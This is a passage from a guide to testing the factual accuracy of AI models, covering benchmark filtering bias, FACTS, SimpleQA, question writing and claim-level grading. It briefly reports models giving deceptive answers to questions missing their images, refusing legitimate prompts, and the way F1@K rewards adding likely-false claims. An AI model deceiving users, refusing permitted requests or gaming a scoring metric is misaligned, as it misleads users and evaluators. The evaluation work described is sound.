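The square root keeps a long answer's correct claims from diluting its errors in the score. In an invented example, an answer with one unsupported claim out of five scores 0.45, and an answer with four out of 20 scores 0.89, though 20% of the claims are unsupported in both. The method therefore favours prompts that lead to long answers. It also favours prompts on which the web offers little evidence, because undecidable claims count towards the score even though they may well be true. In the paper's results, Llama 3.1 405B had a smaller share of unsupported claims than the other models but the largest share of undecidable ones, mainly because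 it used more subjective words such as "solid" and "well-known".

The finished set has three tiers, based on the strength of the chatbots that originally answered the prompts. The Hard tier contains prompts that people had given to the strongest chatbots in the collection, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the researchers tested the newer GPT-4o, their checker found support for 92% of its claims on the Easy tier and 76% on the Hard tier.

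Error rates on FactBench don't measure how often models make errors in real use, even though every prompt came from a real user. FactBench kept only about one prompt in 300, chosen for the errors they had produced. It also removed unclear questions, which real users often ask, and highly specific ones, which are likely to involve rare facts. An organisation can apply the same method to its own logs to find topics that need attention, but it should look through the outliers by hand before discarding them.

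A filtered set is also biased against the models used to filter it. In a hypothetical example, models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If testers keep only the 200 questions that A got wrong, B will still score about 80%, but A will score about 0% if its answers are consistent.

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in one part of their test suite by keeping questions that five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) had all failed. They did not intend to rank those five models. But in the web search part, they removed every question that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, even though they do rank that model. To compare two models fairly, testers should filter questions with both models or with neither.

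### Conversations that users reported

Users find errors that testers would not think to look for. To test GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, removed identifying details and had Astra answer them. It measured how often an answer contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. An answer that corrects a reported date but invents a name fails only the first measure. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning.

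OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to errors, so their error rates shouldn't be read as production rates, which are likely to be much lower. The number of user reports can't supply a production rate either, because users report only the errors they notice. They will notice a wrong closing time when they find the shop shut, but may not notice a wrong pension rule for years. Some reports will also be mistaken, so testers have to check each one before counting it as an error.

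Comparing models fairly on reported conversations is difficult because a conversation enters the set only after a model has failed. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions wrongly, and users report 100 of the wrong answers. If testers put those 100 questions to the same model again, it will get about 80 right. It would appear to have fixed 80% of these errors, even though it hasn't changed. Testers should therefore rerun the old model alongside the new one and compare the two new sets of answers.

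Even then, some bias may remain. If most of the reports concern the old model, the set will contain many questions that the old model persistently gets wrong and few that expose the new model's weak points. Some of Astra's advantage could come from this bias, since the reports came from users of earlier models. Testers can reduce it by adding reports about the new model once people are using it, and by checking that the new model also does better on a sample of ordinary use.

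### Memory, search, documents and images

The same question can test different abilities, depending on what the model can consult. Without tools, the model has to recall the answer from training. With search, it has to find a good source and read it correctly. With a supplied document, it has to keep to what the document supports. With an image, it has to recognise what is shown and often recall facts about it. Testers should give the model the same tools and sources it will have in use, and test each setup separately if there is more than one. OpenAI tested GPT-5 both with and without browsing because ChatGPT browses by default, while many developers who build on the model don't give it browsing tools.

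The table shows the share of wrong claims with browsing on and off. The figures come from the chart cited above and its companion, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The LongFact sets contain model-written questions that require detailed answers about broad concepts or specific things. In FActScore, the model being tested writes biographies of notable people.

| Question set | gpt-5-thinking, on | gpt-5-thinking, off | o3, on | o3, off |
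|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| LongFact-Objects | 0.8% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| FActScore | 1.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 24.2% |

Browsing cut errors in biographies by about three-quarters for both models, but cut o3's errors about concepts by only a quarter. This makes sense, because biographies are full of dates and names that a model can't work out. Each model answered the same prompts with and without browsing, which makes the comparison informative. Browsing mattered less than the choice of model here, since gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with it on all three sets.

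The FACTS suite, which Cheng and colleagues at Google built, has a separate part for each condition:

- Parametric has 2,104 short questions that the model must answer from memory. They concern things many users want to know, and Wikipedia contains the answers.
- Search has 1,884 questions, most of which take several steps, such as naming the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Every model uses the same search engine.
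- Grounding asks for a long answer based only on a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer fails if a single claim lacks support, or if it is too vague to meet the request.
- Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images. An answer must include the essential facts and contradict nothing in the image, the reference facts or common knowledge.

When the benchmark launched in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score. The table gives the percentage of answers marked accurate for the top three models.

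| Part | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 76.4 | 63.2 | 55.8 |
| Search | 83.8 | 63.9 | 77.7 |
| Grounding | 69.0 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| Multimodal | 46.1 | 46.9 | 44.1 |
| Average | 68.8 | 62.1 | 61.8 |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led on Grounding with 76.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on Search with 85.6% and on Parametric with 78.9%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Those scores predate GPT-6 Astra, so anyone choosing a model now should check the live leaderboard.

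The FACTS average gives each part equal weight, which suits few real products. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had almost the same average, but GPT-5 scored 14 points higher with search and 7 points lower from memory. An organisation building a web-search assistant would have had good reason to prefer GPT-5, while one building a document summariser might have preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike OpenAI's browsing test, FACTS uses different questions in each part, so the gap between a model's Parametric (memory) and Search scores doesn't measure how much search helps it. Testers also can't get an error rate by subtracting a score from 100%, because models lose marks for abstaining as well as for wrong answers.

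Cheng and colleagues kept a Search question in FACTS only if three people agreed that its answer was unlikely to change within five years. This keeps the reference answers valid but excludes recently changed rules, a gap that matters for many assistants because models with search often fail on such rules.

Image tests need a further check, because a model may answer without using the image. OpenAI removed the images from the CharXiv question set and counted deceptive responses, such as answers that ignored the missing image. The rate was 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

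### Dividing the questions into strata

A plain random sample contains few questions of the rarer kinds, so testers can divide the population into strata, sample each one separately, and take more questions from the small or dangerous strata than their share of use. The table uses invented numbers to show how this would work for the hypothetical tenant-advice assistant and its 600 questions.

| Stratum | Share of real use | Questions in test | Wrong answers | Error rate |
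|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, main language | 80% | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Routine, second language | 12% | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Legal deadlines, main language | 6% | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Legal deadlines, second language | 2% | 100 | 10 | 10% |

A plain random sample of 600 questions would include only about 12 about deadlines in the second language. If the model's true error rate on such questions is 10%, there is a 28% chance that it would get all 12 right and the testers would see no problem.

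Counting all 600 questions equally gives an error rate of 4.8%, which is too high for ordinary use because the test has so many questions from the difficult strata. To correct this, testers multiply each stratum's error rate by its share of real use and add up the results:

(0.80 × 2%) + (0.12 × 6%) + (0.06 × 4%) + (0.02 × 10%) ≈ 2.8%

This works only if the questions within each stratum are a random sample of what people ask. Questions that testers wrote to be hard, or took from users' reports, belong in a separate set with its own results.

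Topic and language are usually easy to record. Testers should sort questions by harm before they see any answers, based on what could happen to someone who believed a wrong one. User groups matter when they ask about the same rule in different ways. For example, a landlord may ask which deductions are lawful, while a tenant may describe a stained carpet and ask whether the landlord can charge for it.

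Dividing the questions by every factor at once soon makes the strata too small. Four topics, two languages, two levels of harm and three user groups make 48 combinations, or about 12 questions each in a test of 600. It is better to reserve separate samples for the few combinations where errors would be worst, and to report results for the other groups one at a time.

Share of real use shouldn't be the only basis for choosing questions. A group may rarely use the assistant because it serves them badly, and weighting by use would then make the problem look smaller than it is.

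### Questions the assistant should decline

A specialised assistant also gets questions it wasn't built for. People will ask the tenant-advice assistant about tax on rental income, deposit rules in another country, or a rash they think comes from damp. The assistant should decline these questions and, where possible, suggest who can help. A test plan should include them, because the assistant's documents don't cover them and nobody has checked how well it answers them.

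General tests of abstention measure something slightly different. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on AbstentionBench, which includes underspecified, ill-posed and unanswerable questions. The gpt-5-thinking model abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, and o3 on 44%. A good result on AbstentionBench doesn't show that an assistant will keep to its subject, because most out-of-scope questions have an answer, and the model may know it.

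The most useful questions are near the boundary of the assistant's scope. For the tenant-advice assistant, testers could ask about a deposit on a holiday let, or combine a question about deposits with one about tax, where the assistant should answer the deposit part and decline the tax part. Testers also need questions that only look out of scope, to catch an assistant that declines too much. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found this fault in Gemini 1.5 Pro, which refused close to 10% of FactBench's hardest prompts. They read the refusals and judged a quarter of them unjustified. For example, the model treated a request for studies on the interval between COVID vaccinations as a request for medical advice.

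Testers should report how many out-of-scope questions the assistant answered and how many in-scope questions it declined, and keep both counts separate from the factual error rate. Suppose an assistant makes errors in 20 of 500 in-scope answers (4%) and correctly declines 100 out-of-scope questions (again, invented numbers). Pooling all 600 would lower the error rate to 3.3% without making any answer more accurate. If the assistant answers an out-of-scope question correctly, it has broken its instructions but made no factual error. If it answers wrongly, testers should record both faults, because the user has still received a false answer.

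## Writing questions with one checkable answer

Short questions with a single right answer are the easiest to grade, because the grader only has to compare two short pieces of text. Writing them is harder, because the testers have to make sure that each question has only one right answer and that they have recorded it correctly. Otherwise, the test will mark correct answers as wrong.

### From a fact to a finished question

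Writing one question takes six steps:

1. The writer picks a fact with a short answer, such as a name, date or number. Yes-or-no questions are a poor choice because a model that guesses will be right about half the time.
2. The writer finds at least two independent sources. Two websites that copied the same encyclopaedia entry count as one. For a law or a company policy, the official text decides, and a second source mainly confirms that the writer has read it correctly.
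3. The writer words the question so that only one answer fits, which usually means naming the place, the period, the unit and the level of detail.
4. The writer records the reference answer, any acceptable variants, the sources and the date of checking.
5. A second person answers the question without seeing the reference answer.
6. If the two answers differ, the testers discard the question, or repair it and give it to someone new.

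The second person should answer blind because people who see a proposed answer tend to look for evidence that it is right. Cheng and colleagues used a different check for the memory questions in FACTS. Three people reviewed each question alongside a candidate answer that Gemini 2.5 Pro had found by searching. They had instructions to look beyond the page supplied and could correct or reject the answer, but they were still more likely to miss a plausible mistake than someone answering blind.

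### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

The best-known set of short factual questions is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how they made it. Paid "AI trainers" wrote questions and linked each one to a page that supported the answer. The answer had to be findable by the end of 2023 and unlikely to change. The trainers then looked at four answers to each question from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. ChatGPT flagged questions that broke the rules, for example by leaving out a unit, and the trainers revised them.

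A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. The researchers kept a question only if the two answers matched, the second trainer agreed it had one indisputable and lasting answer, and the sources came from at least two websites. That left 4,326 questions.

As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and matched the reference answer on 94.4%. The researchers looked at the other 56 by hand:

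- In 15 cases the trainer was right and the automatic grader had made a mistake.
- In seven the answer was incomplete, such as a year when the question asked for a month and year.
- In six the trainer had contradicted the source they cited.
- The remaining 28 revealed a fault in the question or its reference answer.

About 3% of the questions were faulty. One asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, but two reputable websites gave different dates. A third asked when an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but it was shown in both 2014 and 2015.

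The 3% estimate leaves out any mistake that all three trainers shared. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so the trainers may often have read the same page.

### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They found wrong reference answers, a lot of repetition, and too many questions of certain types in the original set.

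| Step | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Remove questions with very similar meanings | 224 | 2,871 |
| Remove questions with very similar wording | 207 | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content | 809 | 1,855 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 637 | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous or disputed questions without numerical answers | 101 | 1,117 |
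| Remove numerical questions whose sources differ by more than 5% | 44 | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

Repetitive questions could inflate a model's score on SimpleQA. The test had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, so a model that had learned one list of dates could gain almost three percentage points. Dates also made up a third of all answers. They make up 22% of the new set, according to *SimpleQA Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test on new models.

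Haas and colleagues removed only 145 questions for ambiguity or conflicting sources, but that was 12% of the 1,218 left at that stage, four times the rate that Wei and colleagues estimated. Part of the difference is probably due to a more thorough search for conflicts, since Haas and colleagues used several models with web search. Another likely cause is that, when choosing among similar questions in earlier steps, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong.

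Filtering for hard questions also raises the share of faulty ones, because a good model's correct answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 of 1,000 questions are faulty, and a model is marked wrong on all 30 and on 10% of the rest. If testers keep only the questions it failed, they have 97 sound questions and 30 faulty ones, and the faulty share rises from 3% to 24%. Testers should therefore recheck the reference answers after filtering.

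### Narrowing a question to one answer

Natural Questions, an older set built from Google searches, includes the question "Who is the richest club in the championship?" The reference answer is Manchester City, so GPT-4o's answer, Leicester City, counted as wrong. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, note that the question doesn't specify the championship, the date or what "richest" means. If it means the Championship in English football, the reference answer can't be right, because Manchester City plays in the division above.

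Huang and colleagues used a model to find questions like this in four popular sets, and classified between 16% and 53% as underspecified, meaning that they were unclear without more context. These figures are rough, since the model's labels matched those of experts only 77% of the time. When other models rewrote the questions to be more specific, scores usually rose. GPT-4o's score on one set, based on word overlap with the reference answers, rose from 34.6% to 51.8%.

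The rewriting models could see the reference answers, so the researchers treat these gains as an upper limit. Rewriting a question to fit its reference answer is also risky if that answer is wrong. One question asks who wrote the wedding march known as "Here Comes the Bride", and the reference answer is Mendelssohn. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered Wagner. Rewriting the question to point to Mendelssohn's march would make it match its reference answer but hide that the model had been right. Testers should establish the correct answer from the sources before rewording the question.

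The table shows a question for the invented tenant-advice assistant being repaired in stages. Suppose the law gives landlords 14 days to return a deposit if the tenant accepts the deductions and 30 days if the tenant disputes them. Suppose also that before 2026 the 14-day deadline was 10 days.

| Version | What is still wrong |
|---|---|
| When will I get my deposit back? | It could be about the legal deadline or the usual wait |
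| How long does a landlord have to return a deposit? | The answer depends on whether there is a dispute |
| How long does a landlord have to return a deposit if the tenant accepts the deductions? | The deadline changed in 2026, and the starting point is missing |
| A tenancy ended in March 2026 and the tenant accepts the deductions. How many days after getting the keys back does the landlord have to return the deposit? | Nothing |

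The question writer records "14 calendar days" as the reference answer, lists "two weeks" as acceptable and "14 working days" as wrong, and notes the section of the law and the date they checked it.

Few tenants would ask the final version of the question, so testers should keep the first one as well. The final version tests whether the assistant can state the rule correctly, and the first tests whether it can detect that something is missing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which five models answered the same questions with and without the detail that identified their subject. When that detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined only 34% of the time. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions, removing the detail turned 97 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones. For a vague question, testers should therefore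 write a reference answer that allows either a request for the missing detail or an answer that covers each case.

### What to record with the answer

Numbers need a tolerance. The original SimpleQA grader required an answer to be right to the last significant figure of the reference answer. Haas and colleagues gave each numerical question an acceptable range instead:

| Type of number | Tolerance |
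|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and values that are exact by nature | None |
| Measurements and counts from 51 to 10,000 | About 1% |
| Larger quantities | About 5% |

For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is 8,282, and the new accepted range is 8,199 to 8,365. An answer of 8,333 now counts as correct, though it was wrong under the old rule. Adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score by about two points on the same questions.

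The size of a number is only a crude guide to how much tolerance to allow. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which was 2,111,578, but the accepted range is 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so an answer of 2.2 million would pass. It is better to base the tolerance on how people will use the number. For example, a tenant can manage with an approximate average rent, but a deadline has to be correct to the day.

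Writers should also list other names, spellings and units that count as correct. Without them, many correct answers can be marked wrong. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about images, a second model reviewed answers that the official scoring had marked wrong. On one question set it judged 28–48% of them acceptable, depending on which model had answered. A reference answer may also contain more than the question asks for. If someone asks which city a company is in and the reference answer is "San Francisco, California", "San Francisco" is enough.

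Testers need a rule for grading partial answers before testing starts. If a question asks for the names of Barack Obama's daughters, Haas and colleagues mark "Malia" alone as wrong, but they count the question as not attempted if the model adds that it isn't sure of the other name. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has a separate "partially correct" category for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, such as 25 when the question asks for one decimal place and the reference answer is 24.8. Either rule can work, but testers can avoid most of these cases by asking for one thing at a time and stating the precision they want.

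Some answers change over time. Wei and colleagues avoided these by asking, for example, about a television character's partner in Season 13 instead of her current partner. Like the five-year rule in FACTS, this approach excludes questions about rules that may soon change. Testers can include such questions if they fix the date of the whole test. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes a test that used April 21, 2026 as the date for the reference answers, the date given to the model and the latest date covered by its search tool. Of its 418 questions, 147 had answers that never change, 127 had slow-changing answers and 144 had fast-changing answers. Testers who let a model search the live web can't fix the date of what it finds, so just before each test they should recheck any answers that might have changed.

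A public benchmark can drop a question when sources conflict. An organisation should be more reluctant to do that, because if two of its own pages give different deadlines, its users will see both. The testers should decide in advance which source takes precedence, such as the law over a guidance leaflet, and tell whoever maintains the other page that it is wrong.

### Questions from an organisation's own documents

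Public question sets rarely cover a company's returns policy or a hospital's procedures. IMDA encourages organisations with specialised assistants to write their own questions, covering what users commonly ask and points where accuracy is critical, such as doses or legally binding actions. It also recommends involving subject experts.

A writer can take a passage, ask about one fact in it and record the passage as the source. They then need to search the other documents, because a rule on one page may have an exception on another. A model can write questions much faster. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system to write, filter and revise all 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience, and their examples show what tends to go wrong. The system first asked "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many right answers, and then narrowed it to a Privy Council case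 decided in 2020. Another question was about an error in "the example", which makes sense only to someone looking at the page. The system discarded a question about when a programming language's documentation was last modified, because it tested knowledge of one source instead of the subject.

Machine-written questions can also be too easy. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared them with human questions on four document collections, two of them internal to the software company Pega, using about 100 questions of each kind per collection. On three collections, including both of Pega's, the machine-written questions were more specific and technical, while real users' questions were often general or vague. The assistants consistently did worse on the human questions. One retrieved passage was usually enough to answer a machine-written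 question but often not a human one.

Search settings ranked in much the same order on machine-written questions as on real users' questions, but the best language model often differed between the two, and sometimes the order of the models was reversed. The experiment compared only four search settings and five models, all now old, so we can't tell from it how often this would happen today. Still, the results are a good reason to use machine-written questions for adjusting the search and real users' questions for choosing a model or estimating an error rate.

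A model may also misread the passage and record a wrong reference answer. If testers then use the same model to check the question, or test an assistant built on it, the model may well repeat the mistake, and the error will count as a right answer. A person who knows the subject should therefore answer all the machine-written questions about high-risk topics, and at least a random sample of the rest, without seeing the reference answers.

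### Why faulty questions matter most for strong models

Suppose 3% of the questions are faulty and the model gets all of those marked wrong. Then:

measured error rate = 3% + 97% × (error rate on sound questions)

| Error rate on sound questions | Measured error rate | Share of recorded errors caused by faulty questions |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41.8% | 7% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 24% |
| 3% | 5.9% | 51% |
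| 1% | 4.0% | 76% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |

Faulty questions hardly matter when a model gets 40% of SimpleQA wrong from memory, but they can account for most of the recorded errors when a strong model has web search. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools answered nearly every question correctly, even on their cleaned set.

If 3% of a test's questions have faulty reference answers, a measured error rate of 3% could come from a model that made no mistakes, or from one that got about 3% of the sound questions wrong but matched the reference answers on the faulty ones. Faulty answers also distort comparisons between models. A model that gets 1% of sound questions wrong makes twice as many errors on them as one that gets 0.5% wrong, but if both are marked wrong on every faulty question, their measured error rates would be about 4.0% and 3.5%. A pass mark can even become impossible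 to reach for a model that answers every question correctly. In a test of 600 questions, 18 would be faulty, while a pass mark of 2% allows only 12 wrong answers.

In two large audits, many apparent model failures turned out to be faults in the tests. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined 15 older question sets on which models already did well. On most of them, faulty questions or reference answers caused more than half of the apparent failures. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. On three sets taken from public sources, 148 of the 152 failures were the fault of the question, the reference answer or the grader. After the physicists repaired 29 problems and dropped one from another set of 50 advanced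 problems, the model's accuracy on that set rose from 61% to 87%.

Some of a strong model's remaining errors are real failures. After removing the faulty questions, Vendrow and colleagues still found that models failed on simple tasks. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink". Most of the models they tested couldn't work out what "it" was.

To find faulty questions, researchers have given each question to several models and checked by hand every one that at least one model got wrong. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong reference answer or no objective answer, compared with 3% of the others. Land also warns that later benchmarks often copy questions along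 with their errors, so anyone who borrows public questions should look for a corrected version.

Looking for faulty questions among those that models fail is efficient, but it doesn't reveal how many questions are faulty overall. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, has this limitation because its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but scored zero on. Checking only failures also biases the result, since it can change answers from wrong to right but never the reverse. Testers should therefore also check a random sample of the questions that the model passed. Checkers shouldn't know which model gave which answer, and if they drop a question, they should drop it for every model.

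## Checking long answers claim by claim

A question such as "Who was Marie Curie?" has many good answers, and two of them may not share a single sentence. A grader can't simply compare such an answer with one recorded in advance. Instead, testers break it into claims and look for evidence about each one:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, with names in place of "she" or "the company".
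3. Drop whatever nobody could check, such as opinions, advice and fiction.
4. Search for evidence on each remaining claim, on the web or in a chosen set of sources.
5. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or undecided.

Take this invented answer: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won a Nobel Prize in 1903 and another in 1911. She discovered radium with her husband and named it after Poland. She was the most inspiring scientist of her age, and she wrote most of her notes at night." Suppose a search finds nothing about when she wrote her notes.

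| Claim after splitting and rewriting | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903 | Official list of winners | Supported |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911 | Official list of winners | Supported |
| Marie Curie discovered radium with her husband | Biographies agree | Supported |
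| Marie Curie named radium after Poland | She named polonium after Poland; "radium" comes from the Latin for "ray" | Contradicted |
| Marie Curie was the most inspiring scientist of her age | None needed | Dropped as opinion |
| Marie Curie wrote most of her notes at night | Nothing either way | Undecided |

Of the seven checked claims that remain, five are supported, one is contradicted, and one is undecided. The claim-level error rate is 14% if only the contradicted claim counts as wrong, and 29% if the undecided one does too.

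Some claims have several parts. Under the rules in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a claim passes only if the evidence supports every part, and it fails if the evidence contradicts any part. If the grader had left "discovered radium with her husband and named it after Poland" as one claim, the whole claim would have failed.

### How finely to split

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that there is no natural point at which to stop splitting an answer into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but it also implies that at least one state has such a ban and that California exists. Trivial claims like these are nearly always true, so splitting an answer more finely makes it look more accurate. Song and colleagues found that one older method turned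 a single remark about a Napoleonic museum into four claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". If one of an answer's ten claims is wrong and the grader adds three trivial true ones, the measured error rate drops from 10% to below 8%.

Other claims lose their meaning when split. One example is the claim that winning a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. If this were split, a grader could confirm that he won and that he has the reputation without confirming that the win strengthened the reputation. Song and colleagues suggest a workable rule, which is that each claim should describe one event or state, with the details of time and place a reader needs to identify it.

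Claims can also lose context when they are extracted from an answer. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, an answer describes a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supported government regulations. The grader extracts "John Smith supports government regulations", finds that he has opposed regulation of healthcare, and marks a true statement false. To catch this error, Metropolitansky and Larson write a second version of the claim that includes all the available context, check both versions, and see whether the verdict changes. Testers can do the same with a sample of claims.

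They should read the evidence as well as the verdict. In another example, "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" becomes "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could confirm the shortened claim with a page about a different Miller, who designs buildings.

Metropolitansky and Larson also built Claimify, a claim splitter that drops a sentence if readers would probably disagree about what it means. This avoids unfair verdicts, but Claimify drops the whole sentence even when part of it is clear, so a model that writes vaguely has fewer of its statements checked. Testers should report how many sentences they dropped and why. Even people need practice at deciding what is checkable. When three annotators judged whether sentences contained factual claims, their agreement was 0.44 in the first practice round, on a scale where 0 is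 chance and 1 is perfect. After two practice rounds it reached 0.72.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Much of today's practice goes back to a method that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FActScore*. They asked three assistants for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into short facts, starting from a model's draft, and a separate group checked the facts against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71%. Checking one biography cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a model judge whether each fact is true.

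These assistants are long out of date, but two of the findings still matter for testers. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so grading each sentence as a whole would have been too coarse. Facts were also less accurate later in a biography, so checking only the first paragraph to save money would overestimate accuracy.

FActScore averages the scores of separate answers instead of pooling their claims, so a score of 71% doesn't mean that 29% of all claims were false. Suppose one answer has two claims, one of them wrong, and another has 18 claims, all correct. The average error rate per answer is 25%, but only 5% of the claims are wrong.

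A claim can also fail just because Wikipedia doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's failed claims and found that a sentence on Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For example, PerplexityAI called Eric Hacker his baseball league's pitcher of the year, when he was only pitcher of the week. Seven others failed because the page lacked something that ought to have been there, such as an actor's donations to charity. Such an absence is good evidence against a film role, which Wikipedia would normally list, but weak evidence against a donation.

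SAFE, published in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. It searches Google instead of Wikipedia, rewrites vague claims so that they stand alone, and discards claims that aren't relevant to the question. The same researchers had GPT-4 write the LongFact questions, which cover 38 topics. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted some claims that didn't need checking, such as "3.2 is a number", and some that couldn't be checked, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV". They also found that its relevance step discarded some claims that were worth checking.

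Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to fix these faults. It extracts only checkable claims. When extracting claims from a sentence, it also reads up to three sentences before and one after, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. It then uses each claim as a Google query and has a model judge the claim against up to ten results. When three people compared lists of claims from the two methods, they preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

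VeriScore has only two verdicts, supported and unsupported. When people checked 320 claims against the search results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% undecided. VeriScore's verdicts would therefore put 45% of these claims under unsupported, even though the evidence contradicted only 3%. This is another reason to report undecided claims separately. Some claims were too vague to trace, such as one about an unnamed review in a medical journal. Others needed more evidence than a page of search results could provide. For example, one claim said that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, but no result mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers. Testers should send undecided claims on high-risk topics to someone who knows the subject.

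### OpenAI's two-step check

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on LongFact and on FActScore's biographies, and had its o3 model do all the checking in two steps. First, o3 listed each factual claim relevant to the prompt once, as a self-contained sentence, keeping the claims in their original order so that related ones stayed together. Then separate instances of o3 each took a batch of ten claims, searched the web up to three times per claim, and marked each one true, false or unsure, with links to the evidence.

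The grader received the original prompt and the full answer with each batch, which helps when a claim has lost its context. OpenAI's instructions warn that the first step may have copied a claim wrongly. Under its rules, a claim counts as an error only if the evidence also contradicts the answer itself. In the podcast example, the grader could look back at the answer, see that John Smith was talking about electric vehicles, and not count the claim as an error.

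OpenAI made an exception for models that it tested without web access. If such a model wrote that no reliable information about someone was available online, the grader ignored the claim, even if it was false. That is reasonable for measuring what a model knows, but a product test should count such a false claim as an error, because the user can't tell that the model never searched the web.

A test with 600 answers of ten claims each could need as many as 18,000 searches. *EAVer* (2026) describes a way to reduce this number. The checking model rates its confidence in each claim, groups the claims by subject, and searches for a group only if it has medium or low confidence in at least one of them. The model could give a false claim a high confidence rating and never look it up, so testers who use this approach should also search for a random sample of the high-confidence claims.

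### Precision, recall and F1@K

SAFE and VeriScore combine accuracy with a measure of how much the answer contains, so that a model can't get a top score by writing one safe sentence. If T is the number of checked claims, S is the number supported, and K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should have, then:

precision = S ÷ T

recall = min(1, S ÷ K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

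F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is low if either is low. It is zero if no claim is supported. The table compares two hypothetical answers with K set at 20.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checked claims (T) | 10 | 32 |
| Supported claims (S) | 9 | 24 |
| Unsupported claims | 1 | 8 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| F1@20 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

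The long answer scores much higher, though it has eight times as many unsupported claims. If K were 10, the short answer would win with a score of 0.90. The two answers tie when K is 11, and the long one wins at any higher value.

F1@K can reward guessing. For an answer with fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (T + K). Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The short answer scores 0.60, so any extra claim with a better than 30% chance of being right would raise its score on average. A model that learned to maximise this score would add claims it had good reason to think were false.

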